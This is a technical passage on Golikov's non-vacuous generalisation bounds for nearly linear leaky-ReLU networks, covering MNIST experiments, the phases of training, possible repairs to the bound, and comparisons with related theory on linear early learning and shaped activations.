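Reducing q increases the margin, which reduces the distance term but raises the margin risk. In the aligned linear network, an example clears the margin if its coordinate along b, multiplied by its label, is at least 1/(sq). Over the training set, this product averages s and has mean square 1. For s = 0.5 and q = 1, the threshold is 2. Because the mean square is 1, at most a quarter of the examples can reach this threshold, so the margin risk is at least 3/4 and the bound is useless.

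To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the product is normally distributed with this average and mean square. The best linear classifier then has an error of 28%. Each total below is the sum of the margin risk of the aligned linear network, the counting term of 0.13 and the second-order distance term at r = 10.

| q | Margin risk | Distance term, ε = 0.01 | Total, ε = 0.001 | Total, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
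| 1 | 0.96 | 0.004 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

At ε = 0.001 the distance term is small enough to allow a tiny margin, and the total is within about 15 percentage points of the true error. At ε = 0.01 the best choice is q ≈ 15, but the total is still about 0.53. Data with a stronger linear signal would bring it below 1/2.

### What is known before training

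Most of the bound's inputs are available in advance. The user chooses ε, the depth, the precision and δ. The initial weights give β and ρ, and the training set gives d, m and s. Computing s takes one pass over the whitened data, because b is an average.

The theorem requires the stopping time t and the margin γ to be fixed before the sample is drawn, but their formulas contain s, which depends on the sample. A union bound over candidate pairs of t and γ solves this and barely loosens the bound, as it does for t alone. The training set is still not enough to establish that the correlation matrix C is known or that the assumption on the projected error holds.

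Computing the margin risk on the training set requires the trained leaky-ReLU network. Golikov expects this risk to be below 1/2 at the linear learning time if q is large enough, but does not prove it. The a priori result therefore bounds only the generalisation gap, not the final error.

For very small ε, the first-order proxy could fill this gap. In the worked example with ε = 0.001, the network's scores differ from those of g₁ by at most 0.023γ on average over the training set, so they differ by γ or more on at most 2.3% of the examples. The margin risk of the network at γ is therefore at most that of g₁ at 2γ, plus 0.023. This would give a bound on the error without training the leaky-ReLU network, though obtaining g₁ would require training the linear network. At ε = 0.01, the added term rises from 0.023 to 0.24.

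## Where the nearly linear bound is non-vacuous in experiments

Golikov evaluated the bound on the two-class MNIST task, using all 60,000 training images and networks with 64 units per hidden layer. The default setup uses two layers, 7×7 images and 32 bits per number in the counting term. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 approximates gradient flow, so one unit of training time t takes 1,000 steps.

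Golikov draws the initial weights using the PyTorch library's standard random scheme, then rescales every layer to a spectral norm of β. Without rescaling, the first layer would have a spectral norm of about 1.2 and the output row a length of about 0.6. Most of the experiments use β = 0.001, so these networks start with weights hundreds of times smaller than usual.

### Results by factor

The table lists the main results for the second-order proxy. "Below 1/2" means that the sum of the margin risk, the counting term and the distance term falls below 1/2, the error of random guessing, at some point in training. The last column gives 1/2 minus the counting term, which the other two terms must sum to less than for the total to be below 1/2.

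| Images | First layer | Nonlinearity ε | Bits | Total bound | Counting term | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | random | 0.001 | 32 | below 1/2 for β up to 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 7×7 | rank one | 0.01 | 16 or 32 | below 1/2 | 0.10 or 0.13 | 0.40 or 0.37 |
| 14×14 | rank one | 0.001 | 16 | below 1/2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 28×28 | rank one | 0.001 | 16 | slightly above 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

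For full-size images, the margin risk and the distance term must therefore add up to slightly more than 0.12. Because these images do not appear to span all directions, this last run only indicates how the formula behaves.

The result at ε = 0.01 is close to the limit. In the previous section's illustration, where the labels have a correlation of s = 0.5 with the best linear direction, the total was about 0.53 with 32-bit numbers and would be about 0.49 with 16-bit numbers. Golikov also found that halving the precision improves the bound only slightly.

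The margin γ must suit the stopping time. Golikov tried margins of β², β²/10 and β²/100, and found that the bound is non-vacuous for small β if the margin is chosen well. Early in training, few scores exceed a large margin, so the margin risk is high. Later the distance term dominates, and it does so sooner for a small margin. In the same illustration, with ε = 0.001 and a random first layer, the total is below 1/2 from t ≈ 2.8 to t ≈ 5.5 for the margin β², and from t ≈ 0.7 to t ≈ 1.8 for β²/100. If we restore the factor of ρ that seems to be missing from the theorem, the total still falls below 1/2 for β², but only until t ≈ 4.3, and it never does for β²/100.

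The bound improves as β shrinks and then settles at a limit, as the theory predicts.

Starting the first layer with rank one reduces ρ from about 3.7 to 1, which shrinks the distance term. Golikov observed that it also speeds up learning. The linear equations suggest this is because a full random first layer sends many unrelated signals to the output, and the useful direction has to outgrow all of them. A random rank-one layer sends only one, and a random output row picks up little of it. With s = 0.5 and t = 2.3, the angle between the network's direction and the best linear one is typically about 7° for a rank-one start and about 15° for a full random layer.

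At ε = 0.001, the second-order proxy gives a much stronger bound than the first-order one. At ε = 0.01, the margin risk, the counting term and the distance term are similar in size around the linear learning time, so reducing only one of them has a limited effect. For larger ε, the distance term dominates.

Depth makes the bound considerably worse, even with ε = 0.001, 16-bit numbers and a rank-one first layer. The counting term is the same at every depth, so the increase must come from the other two terms. Random hidden layers probably contribute. A random 64×64 layer with spectral norm β multiplies the length of a typical vector by only about β/2, but the cap u allows for the full β in every layer. The cap therefore exceeds the actual scores from the start, and each additional layer widens the gap.

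These experiments fix the width at 64. The formula does not contain the width, but a random first layer with 1,024 units would have ρ ≈ 5.7 instead of 3.7. This would raise the early distance term by about a third, or double it once the missing factor of ρ is included. A rank-one initialisation avoids this increase at any width.

### Measuring the terms instead of bounding them

The theorem replaces the proxy's gap and the distance between network and proxy with upper limits, and both limits may be far too high. To find out how much they loosen the bound, Golikov measured the two quantities directly by training a linear network in exactly the same way as the leaky-ReLU network, building the proxies from the trained weights, and using the MNIST test images to estimate the averages over new data. Adding the measured terms to the margin risk gives the best value the proxy method could reach,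 even with perfect inequalities.

This best-case test uses 14×14 images and much larger nonlinearities, starting at ε = 0.1. With the second-order proxy, the total stays below the error of random guessing up to ε = 0.4, where the activation multiplies negative values by 0.6. The theorem itself requires this factor to be at least 0.99 on the smaller 7×7 images.

The measured total is not a usable guarantee, because it requires both trained networks and a set of test images, and anyone who has those can test the leaky-ReLU network directly. Measuring the total is useful for separating what is lost to crude inequalities from what is lost to the method.

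It also showed that the gap of every proxy was negligible throughout training and at every margin. Nearly all of the counting term, which is 0.19 or 0.27 for these images, is therefore slack. The measured total came mainly from the margin risk and the distance divided by γ.

### The three phases of training

The training curves of the leaky-ReLU network fall into three phases, which Golikov identifies by comparing the network with the best linear model.

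In the first phase, the classification error falls to that of the best linear model while the squared error stays where it would be if every score were zero. This is the silent alignment described in the previous section.

The second phase begins when the network escapes the origin. Its squared error drops to the level of the best linear model, and both errors then stay there for a while. In the third phase both fall below that level, which is possible only because the network has started to use its nonlinearity.

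The best-case total for the second-order proxy becomes non-vacuous early in the first phase, soon after the network's own error drops below that of guessing, and stays that way until the third phase begins. For the first-order proxy, even at ε = 0.1, it is non-vacuous only around when the network escapes from the origin and reaches the linear loss.

Golikov points out that the leaky-ReLU network must depart from the linear one before the third phase. If their weights were the same until then, the first-order proxy would equal the trained network, but the measurements show a clear distance between them.

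The leaky-ReLU network's slower learning would explain much of the pattern. If the data are symmetric, so that negating an input also negates its label, then while the scores are small, the absolute-value part of the leaky ReLU cancels on average. This leaves the linear part, which has slope 1 − ε/2, so each layer's norm grows at the rate (1 − ε/2)s instead of s. For s = 0.5, β = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the linear network has learned half of the correlation at t ≈ 13.1, when the leaky-ReLU network has learned about a third.

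The distance between the two should then peak around the escape from the origin and shrink as the slower network catches up. Golikov observed a non-monotonic distance at this transition for both the first-order proxy and the plain linear network. The mismatch is mostly in scale, and the linear correction in the second-order proxy can remove most of it.

### What better inequalities could repair

The method has room for improvement between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.4. Golikov suggests two repairs, and still describes them as possible future improvements in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

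The first is to account for the falling loss, which would slow or stop the growth of the cap u. If u stayed bounded, ε would no longer have to shrink with β when the network learns a fixed fraction of the correlation.

During the first of the three phases, the loss hardly falls, so a proof that tracks it would give almost the same cap as before. This repair would help only once the network escapes from the origin, and the theorem's bound usually becomes vacuous long before then. For instance, with β = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the network escapes at around t = 13, but the longest useful period in the illustration above ended at t ≈ 5.5.

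Even in the second phase, the cap v would keep growing at a rate of about (1 + ρ)s. With ρ = 1 and s = 0.5, it would double about every 0.7 units of time. A repair that covers the whole second phase must therefore also use the corrective feedback of gradient flow, which the proof counts as growth.

The second suggestion is a better bound on the proxy's gap, which was close to zero in the best-case test. But the distance term grows as ε², so even removing the counting term would extend the range of ε only modestly. In the illustration with s = 0.5, a rank-one first layer and scores that grow tenfold, the best choice of margin keeps the total below 1/2 up to ε ≈ 0.008. Without the counting term, this limit would rise to about 0.019.

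The second repair helps more for larger images. At 28×28 the counting term is 0.38, and removing it would reduce the total for the full-size images in the table to slightly more than 0.12.

A third repair, which is not among Golikov's suggestions, follows from the whitening that the theorem already assumes. The proof uses a cruder estimate for new data, with a factor of √d, than for the training set, where the average squared length of W₁x̃ is exactly ‖W₁‖_F². The same identity holds for new data, because the theorem whitens them with the correlation matrix of the whole distribution. It also holds for the derivative of W₁ and for the linear correction. New data therefore contribute no more than the training set does, and the constant in the second-order term becomes

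Φ₂ = 4(L−1) · [ 1 + (L−1)ρ ].

The input dimension d no longer appears. For two layers and ρ = 1, the constant falls from 32 to 8 on 7×7 images and from 116 to 8 on 28×28 images. In the illustration, this roughly doubles the largest usable ε, from 0.008 to 0.015. If the counting term also vanished, it would be about 0.04.

That is still a tenth of the value in the best-case test. We can see where some of the remaining slack comes from by returning to symmetric data and a network with one positive hidden unit, aligned with b. During the first phase, the leaky-ReLU network's scores are smaller than the proxy's by a share of about εst. The linear correction removes this difference except for the part that comes from the absolute value in the activation. The averages on new data and on the training set then add up to at most

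ε² · s · t · a²,

where a is the common norm of the two layers. For 7×7 images, the theorem's limit at this stage is about 32·ε²·t·a². With s = 0.5 it is at least 64 times too large. The third repair reduces the excess to a factor of 16. The rest comes from bounding each effect by its largest possible size, when in this example several of them act in the same direction as the scores and the correction can absorb them.

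### What no inequality can repair

Even perfectly tight inequalities would not help in the third phase. As shown earlier, the bound on the network's error can never be lower than its proxy's true error. Golikov's proxies take their weights from a linear network, so they do not learn the features that let the trained network outperform a linear model. The method can show at most that the network is not much worse than its proxy.

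The bound can even get worse as the network improves. Suppose the proxy misclassifies 20% of the images, both in training and on new data. If the network gives almost the same scores, the bound can be close to 0.20. If further training then reduces the network's margin risk to 10%, at least 10% of the images are ones that the proxy gets wrong and the network gets right by the margin γ. The two scores differ by more than γ on each of these images.

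These images add at least 0.10 to each of the distance terms for the training set and for new data. The total is now at least 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30, even though the network has become more accurate. Each percentage point of accuracy the network gains over its proxy lowers the margin risk by one point and raises the distance terms by at least two points in total.

This calculation explains the behaviour in the third phase, and it holds for any proxy in the decomposition. Reducing ε delays the problem only by making the network less able to use its nonlinearity. Certifying an advantage over linear models would require a proxy that learns the same nonlinear features as the network. Such a proxy would probably depend on more of the data than the d label correlations, in which case the short count that makes Golikov's bound small would no longer apply.

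Other recent bounds avoid the comparison with a linear network by starting from the trained network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) addresses trained deep networks without modifying them, and *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* covers two-layer networks. The guarantee for two-layer networks can be lower than the best linear model's error, but one can compute this guarantee only after training.

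## How close ordinary networks are to linear during training

In Golikov's MNIST experiments, nearly linear networks first learned to classify like the best linear model. Standard ReLU networks with ordinary initial weights go through a similar phase. But Golikov's bound depends on how close the activation is to a straight line, and the activation in ordinary networks is far from one.

### Standard networks learn a linear classifier first

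In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained networks on four two-class tasks. One was Golikov's task of telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but with full-size images. For the image tasks, they used ReLU networks with four convolutional layers and two further layers of 2,000 units. They trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a small learning rate.

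Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still err on different images, so comparing accuracies would not show whether the network had learned the linear classifier. The researchers therefore used mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about the label. They calculated how much the network's prediction further reduces this uncertainty once the linear classifier's prediction is known. Subtracting that amount from the total reduction the network's prediction provides on its own gives the part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains.

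The table gives this share when the network first matches the linear classifier's performance. For comparison, the last column uses a random classifier that performs equally well.

| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
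| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The linear classifier accounts for most of the early success, but a fifth to a quarter remains unexplained. The evidence is weakest for MNIST, where even the random classifier accounts for half. For the third task, many linear classifiers perform equally well, so the researchers chose one by fitting it to the network's predictions, which tends to raise the share it accounts for.

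The networks kept this linear part. The amount of information they shared with the linear classifier stayed level even after they had fitted the whole training set. An 18-layer network also passed through similar stages, in which small convolutional networks with two, four and six layers explained its success. These stages were less distinct for the larger of the small networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that SGD generally learns simpler parts of a function before more complex ones. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) makes a related conjecture about how many steps SGD needs when the labels depend on only a few directions in the data. It proves a special case for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs.

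### Why the early phase is linear

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, gave an explanation for two-layer networks. We can follow the main idea using the kernel that Arora and colleagues derived for wide ReLU networks. For two inputs of length 1 with inner product z, its value is

z·(π − arccos z) / 2π.

Independent inputs in a high dimension d are almost at right angles, so z is typically only about 1/√d. For small z, arccos z is close to π/2 − z, and the kernel is approximately

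z/4 + z²/2π.

The term z/4 is the kernel of a linear model. The term z² is small and its effect varies little, so we can replace it with its average, which only adds a constant to the linear model.

The approximation fails when we compare an input with itself. The kernel is then 1/2, about 1/4 more than the linear model predicts. This excess lets the network memorise single examples, but only slowly. For m examples spread evenly over d dimensions, the linear directions have eigenvalues of about m/(4d), compared with 1/4 for the excess, so the network learns them roughly m/d times as fast as it memorises single examples. The explanation therefore holds only when there are many more examples than dimensions.

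For a leaky ReLU, the matching linear model has slope 1 − ε/2, the average of the activation's two slopes. The ReLU has an average slope of 1/2, which gives the factor 1/4 in the kernel.

The theorem of Hu and colleagues covers all common activations. It assumes inputs whose coordinates are independent after a linear transformation, and it requires both the width n and the sample size m to be at least of order d^(1+a), for some constant a between 0 and 1/4. If gradient descent trains only the first layer, the network and a linear model trained alongside it stay close for about d·ln d/η steps, where η is the learning rate. On well-conditioned data, this is long enough for the linear model to nearly reach its best fit. Unlike the theory of Arora and colleagues, the theorem allows the width to be much smaller than the sample size.

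When the second layer trains as well, the simple model also needs a feature that depends on the input's length. Hu and colleagues showed that this feature matters if the labels depend on length. It has little effect on most high-dimensional data, because the inputs have nearly equal lengths.

In an experiment with 50 input dimensions, 256 hidden units and 20,000 training examples, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable losses for the first 1,000 steps. The linear model then stopped improving, while the network continued to improve. Fully connected and convolutional networks with four hidden layers also followed a linear model for about 1,000 steps when learning to tell cats from horses in 8×8 colour images. The convolutional network stopped following the linear model sooner on full-size CIFAR-10 images.

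These experiments used the error function, a smooth S-shaped activation, and a deliberately small learning rate, so the number of training steps does not carry over to other setups. The networks also started with much larger weights than Golikov's did, which suggests that linear learning does not require weights close to zero.

### Similar predictions are not enough for the bound

A network can agree with a linear classifier on nearly all the data and still be a very nonlinear function. Nakkiran and colleagues showed this with a three-layer network trained on points that lay almost on a line in the plane. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier matched the network's predictions on the data, but the network's decision boundary was highly curved in regions away from the line.

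Agreement of this kind would be enough for Golikov's decomposition, because the decomposition contains only average distances between the network and its proxy. One could even use Hu and colleagues' linear model as the proxy for an ordinary ReLU network. That model has about d parameters, so its own generalisation gap is easy to bound.

The difficulty is that the distance may be large. The theorem limits the mean squared difference to a small negative power of d, but specifies neither the exponent nor the constant. If the mean squared difference were exactly d^(−1/4), for example, the root mean square difference on 7×7 images would be 0.61, and the two distance terms could total 1.2 even with a margin of 1. Reducing that total to 0.2 would require d = 10^8, which would also make the counting term enormously larger.

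Measuring the distance, as in Golikov's best-case test, would mean the guarantee is no longer a priori, and Golikov's explicit limit relies on a small ε. In the earlier worked example, the second-order distance term for a ReLU was 3,700, and it would be the same however linear the network's predictions were.

### Activations that approach a line as the width grows

Golikov acknowledges that nearly linear activations depart from usual practice. Guo, Li and Lerman (2024), in *The effect of Leaky ReLUs on the training and generalization*, give 0.01 and 0.05 as typical slopes for negative inputs, which correspond to ε = 0.99 and 0.95. The non-vacuous bound on 7×7 images requires an ε of about 0.01 or less.

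Activations do become this linear in one line of research. In a very deep ReLU network with random weights, the signals from different inputs become almost identical as they pass through the layers, which makes training difficult. "Shaping" the activation, by bringing it closer to a straight line, prevents this. In *The Neural Covariance SDE*, Li, Nica and Roy (2022) report that earlier work used shaping to train networks faster without normalisation layers, including standard ResNets on ImageNet.

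Li and colleagues worked out how linear the activation should be when width and depth grow together. They set each slope, for positive and negative inputs, to 1 plus a constant divided by √n. If the slope for positive inputs stays at 1, this is a leaky ReLU with ε = c/√n. At n = 10,000 and c = 1, ε is 0.01, which is small enough for Golikov's bound in a two-layer network.

But shaping is meant for networks whose depth L grows in proportion to n. In each layer, the kink raises the correlation between two inputs at right angles by about ε²/2π. Over L layers, the total effect is of order ε²L, which stays constant when ε = c/√n, so the whole network is not close to linear even though its activation is.

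Li and colleagues proved that only the 1/√n rate works. If ε shrinks more slowly, all inputs become perfectly correlated, and if it shrinks faster, the correlations behave as they would in a linear network.

Golikov's bound needs the faster rate because, for very deep networks, its distance term stays finite only if ε falls in proportion to 1/(L − 1). The table compares the two rates for networks whose depth equals their width, with both constants set to 1.

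| Width and depth | Shaped activation, 1/√n | Rate required by the bound, 1/(L − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.082 | 0.0067 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.00098 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.00010 |

At the rate in the last column, the kinks no longer affect the correlations at initialisation. The usual initial weights are a further obstacle because they give each hidden layer a spectral norm near 2. With 150 layers, Golikov's cap on the layer norms would become infinite almost as soon as training began.

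*The Shaped Transformer* (Noci, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended shaping to transformers. A transformer's attention layers mix information between the tokens that represent a text, using weights that depend on the tokens themselves. The shaped version subtracts the weights for uniform attention from these weights and adds the identity matrix, so that each token mostly attends to itself. It also divides the scores that determine the weights by a number that grows with the width.

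In preliminary language-modelling experiments, the shaped transformer without layer normalisation trained about as fast as well-tuned standard transformers. The theory in both papers covers only networks at initialisation, so it does not show how close such networks stay to linear ones during training.

Shaped attention would remove one of Golikov's objections to transformers, that attention is nonlinear even when ε = 0. If we tie the strength of attention to ε, each token attends only to itself at ε = 0 and the network is linear in its input. However, the linear network behind the proxy would then learn without exchanging information between tokens, so the proxy, and therefore the bound, would probably do badly on language.

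### Leaky-ReLU networks that end up linear

On some data, training produces a linear classifier even if the activation is far from linear. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, proved this for two-layer leaky-ReLU networks with any ε strictly between 0 and 1. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input x with label y, the training set also contains −x with label −y.

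While the scores are close to zero, each hidden unit responds to the data almost independently of the others. The kink in the activation cancels on symmetric data, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (2 − ε)·z, so every unit turns towards the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, or towards the opposite of that average. The network then behaves like one with two units. As training continues, these two units come to point in opposite directions with opposite output weights, and by the same formula their sum is exactly linear. The limit is the linear classifier with the largest margin. For a network of width n, the proof holds with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(n−1)) over the random initial weights, if their scale is small enough.

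If we knew before training that the final classifier would be linear, we could bound its generalisation gap for any ε by counting the possible values of its d weights. For 60,000 images of 7×7 pixels, with weights stored at 32 bits, this bound would be about 0.10 and would have no distance term. But the theorem does not apply to this task, because no linear classifier separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The theorem also describes the limit of infinite training time, whereas Golikov's bound requires stopping early.

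Lyu and colleagues also found that the result is fragile without symmetry. Adding three suitable points to any linearly separable data set can make the network converge to a linear decision boundary with a smaller margin than a nonlinear one could achieve.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, replaced symmetry with the condition that the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. They trained only the first layer. In the limit of infinite training time, all units with positive output weights become identical, and so do all units with negative ones. The score has the form

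p·φ(v·x) − q·φ(w·x), with p and q positive.

This function is generally nonlinear, but its decision boundary is linear. The leaky ReLU is homogeneous and strictly increasing for ε below 1, so the score is positive exactly when p·v·x is larger than q·w·x. The argument fails for the ReLU, which gives 0 for all negative inputs.

For Gaussian inputs, the condition requires the dimension d to be at least of order m², where m is the number of examples. With 60,000 examples, that is about 3.6 billion dimensions. Golikov's theorem, by contrast, requires at least as many examples as dimensions.

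In such high dimensions, a linear boundary does not guarantee a small generalisation gap. Frei and colleagues considered data in four clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, with μ₁ and μ₂ at right angles. The first two clusters belong to one class and the last two to the other. The network fits the training data perfectly, but its boundary is linear, and every linear classifier has a 50% error rate on new data from these clusters.

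The same paper reports measurements of ρ, the ratio of the first layer's two norms in Golikov's bound, for a two-layer ReLU network with 512 units trained on CIFAR-10. With standard initial weights, ρ never fell below about 8.6 during training. With initial weights 50 times smaller, it dropped quickly to about 1.8, and the accuracy was essentially the same. Golikov's proof does not use this reduction, because it uses the initial value of ρ to bound the Frobenius norm throughout training.

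### Why other bounds favour a strongly nonlinear activation

Guo and colleagues' recommendation seems to contradict Golikov's result. Their bounds for very wide, deep networks are best for the absolute value, φ(z) = |z|. This is the leaky ReLU formula at ε = 2, where the linear part of the activation is zero.

Their main theorem concerns how quickly gradient descent reduces the training error. Each step reduces the error by at least a fixed fraction, which is proportional to

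ε² / ( 1 + (1 − ε)² ).

This expression measures the jump in the activation's slope at zero, after rescaling to keep the signals at a constant size.

| Nonlinearity ε | Value of the expression | Guaranteed training time relative to ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0 | no guarantee |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 20,000 |
| 1 (ReLU) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (absolute value) | 2 | 0.5 |

The theorem covers arbitrary labels, including random ones. A linear network cannot fit random labels when there are many more examples than dimensions, so the guarantee must disappear at ε = 0. Golikov's theorem bounds only the generalisation gap, which can be small even if a nearly linear network fits the training data badly.

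Guo and colleagues also bound the error on new data in a regression problem. In this bound, the absolute value is the best activation only for large data sets, deep networks and short training, and its advantage comes from the training-error term. The terms for the network's complexity depend on ε through the square root of the expression above, which is largest for the absolute value, so they favour a more linear activation, as Golikov's bound does.

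With short training, their bound is of order ln n, although the target values have constant size. Always predicting zero would give a better guarantee in a wide network, so the result can rank activation functions but gives no useful guarantee for any of them. The required width is also impractically large, because it grows at least as fast as m⁵, which is about 8 × 10²³ for m = 60,000 examples.

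Whether an absolute-value or a linear activation is better depends on the data. A network without biases that uses the absolute value gives x and −x the same score. In the symmetric data of Lyu and colleagues, x and −x have opposite labels, so this network gets half the examples wrong, while a linear network can classify all of them correctly. The training theorem of Guo and colleagues permits such pairs because it requires only that inputs be some distance apart, so it needs a further condition at ε = 2. In the four clusters of Frei and colleagues, x and −x have the same label. No linear classifier beats guessing there, but two absolute-value units can compute |μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x|, whose sign is the correct label.
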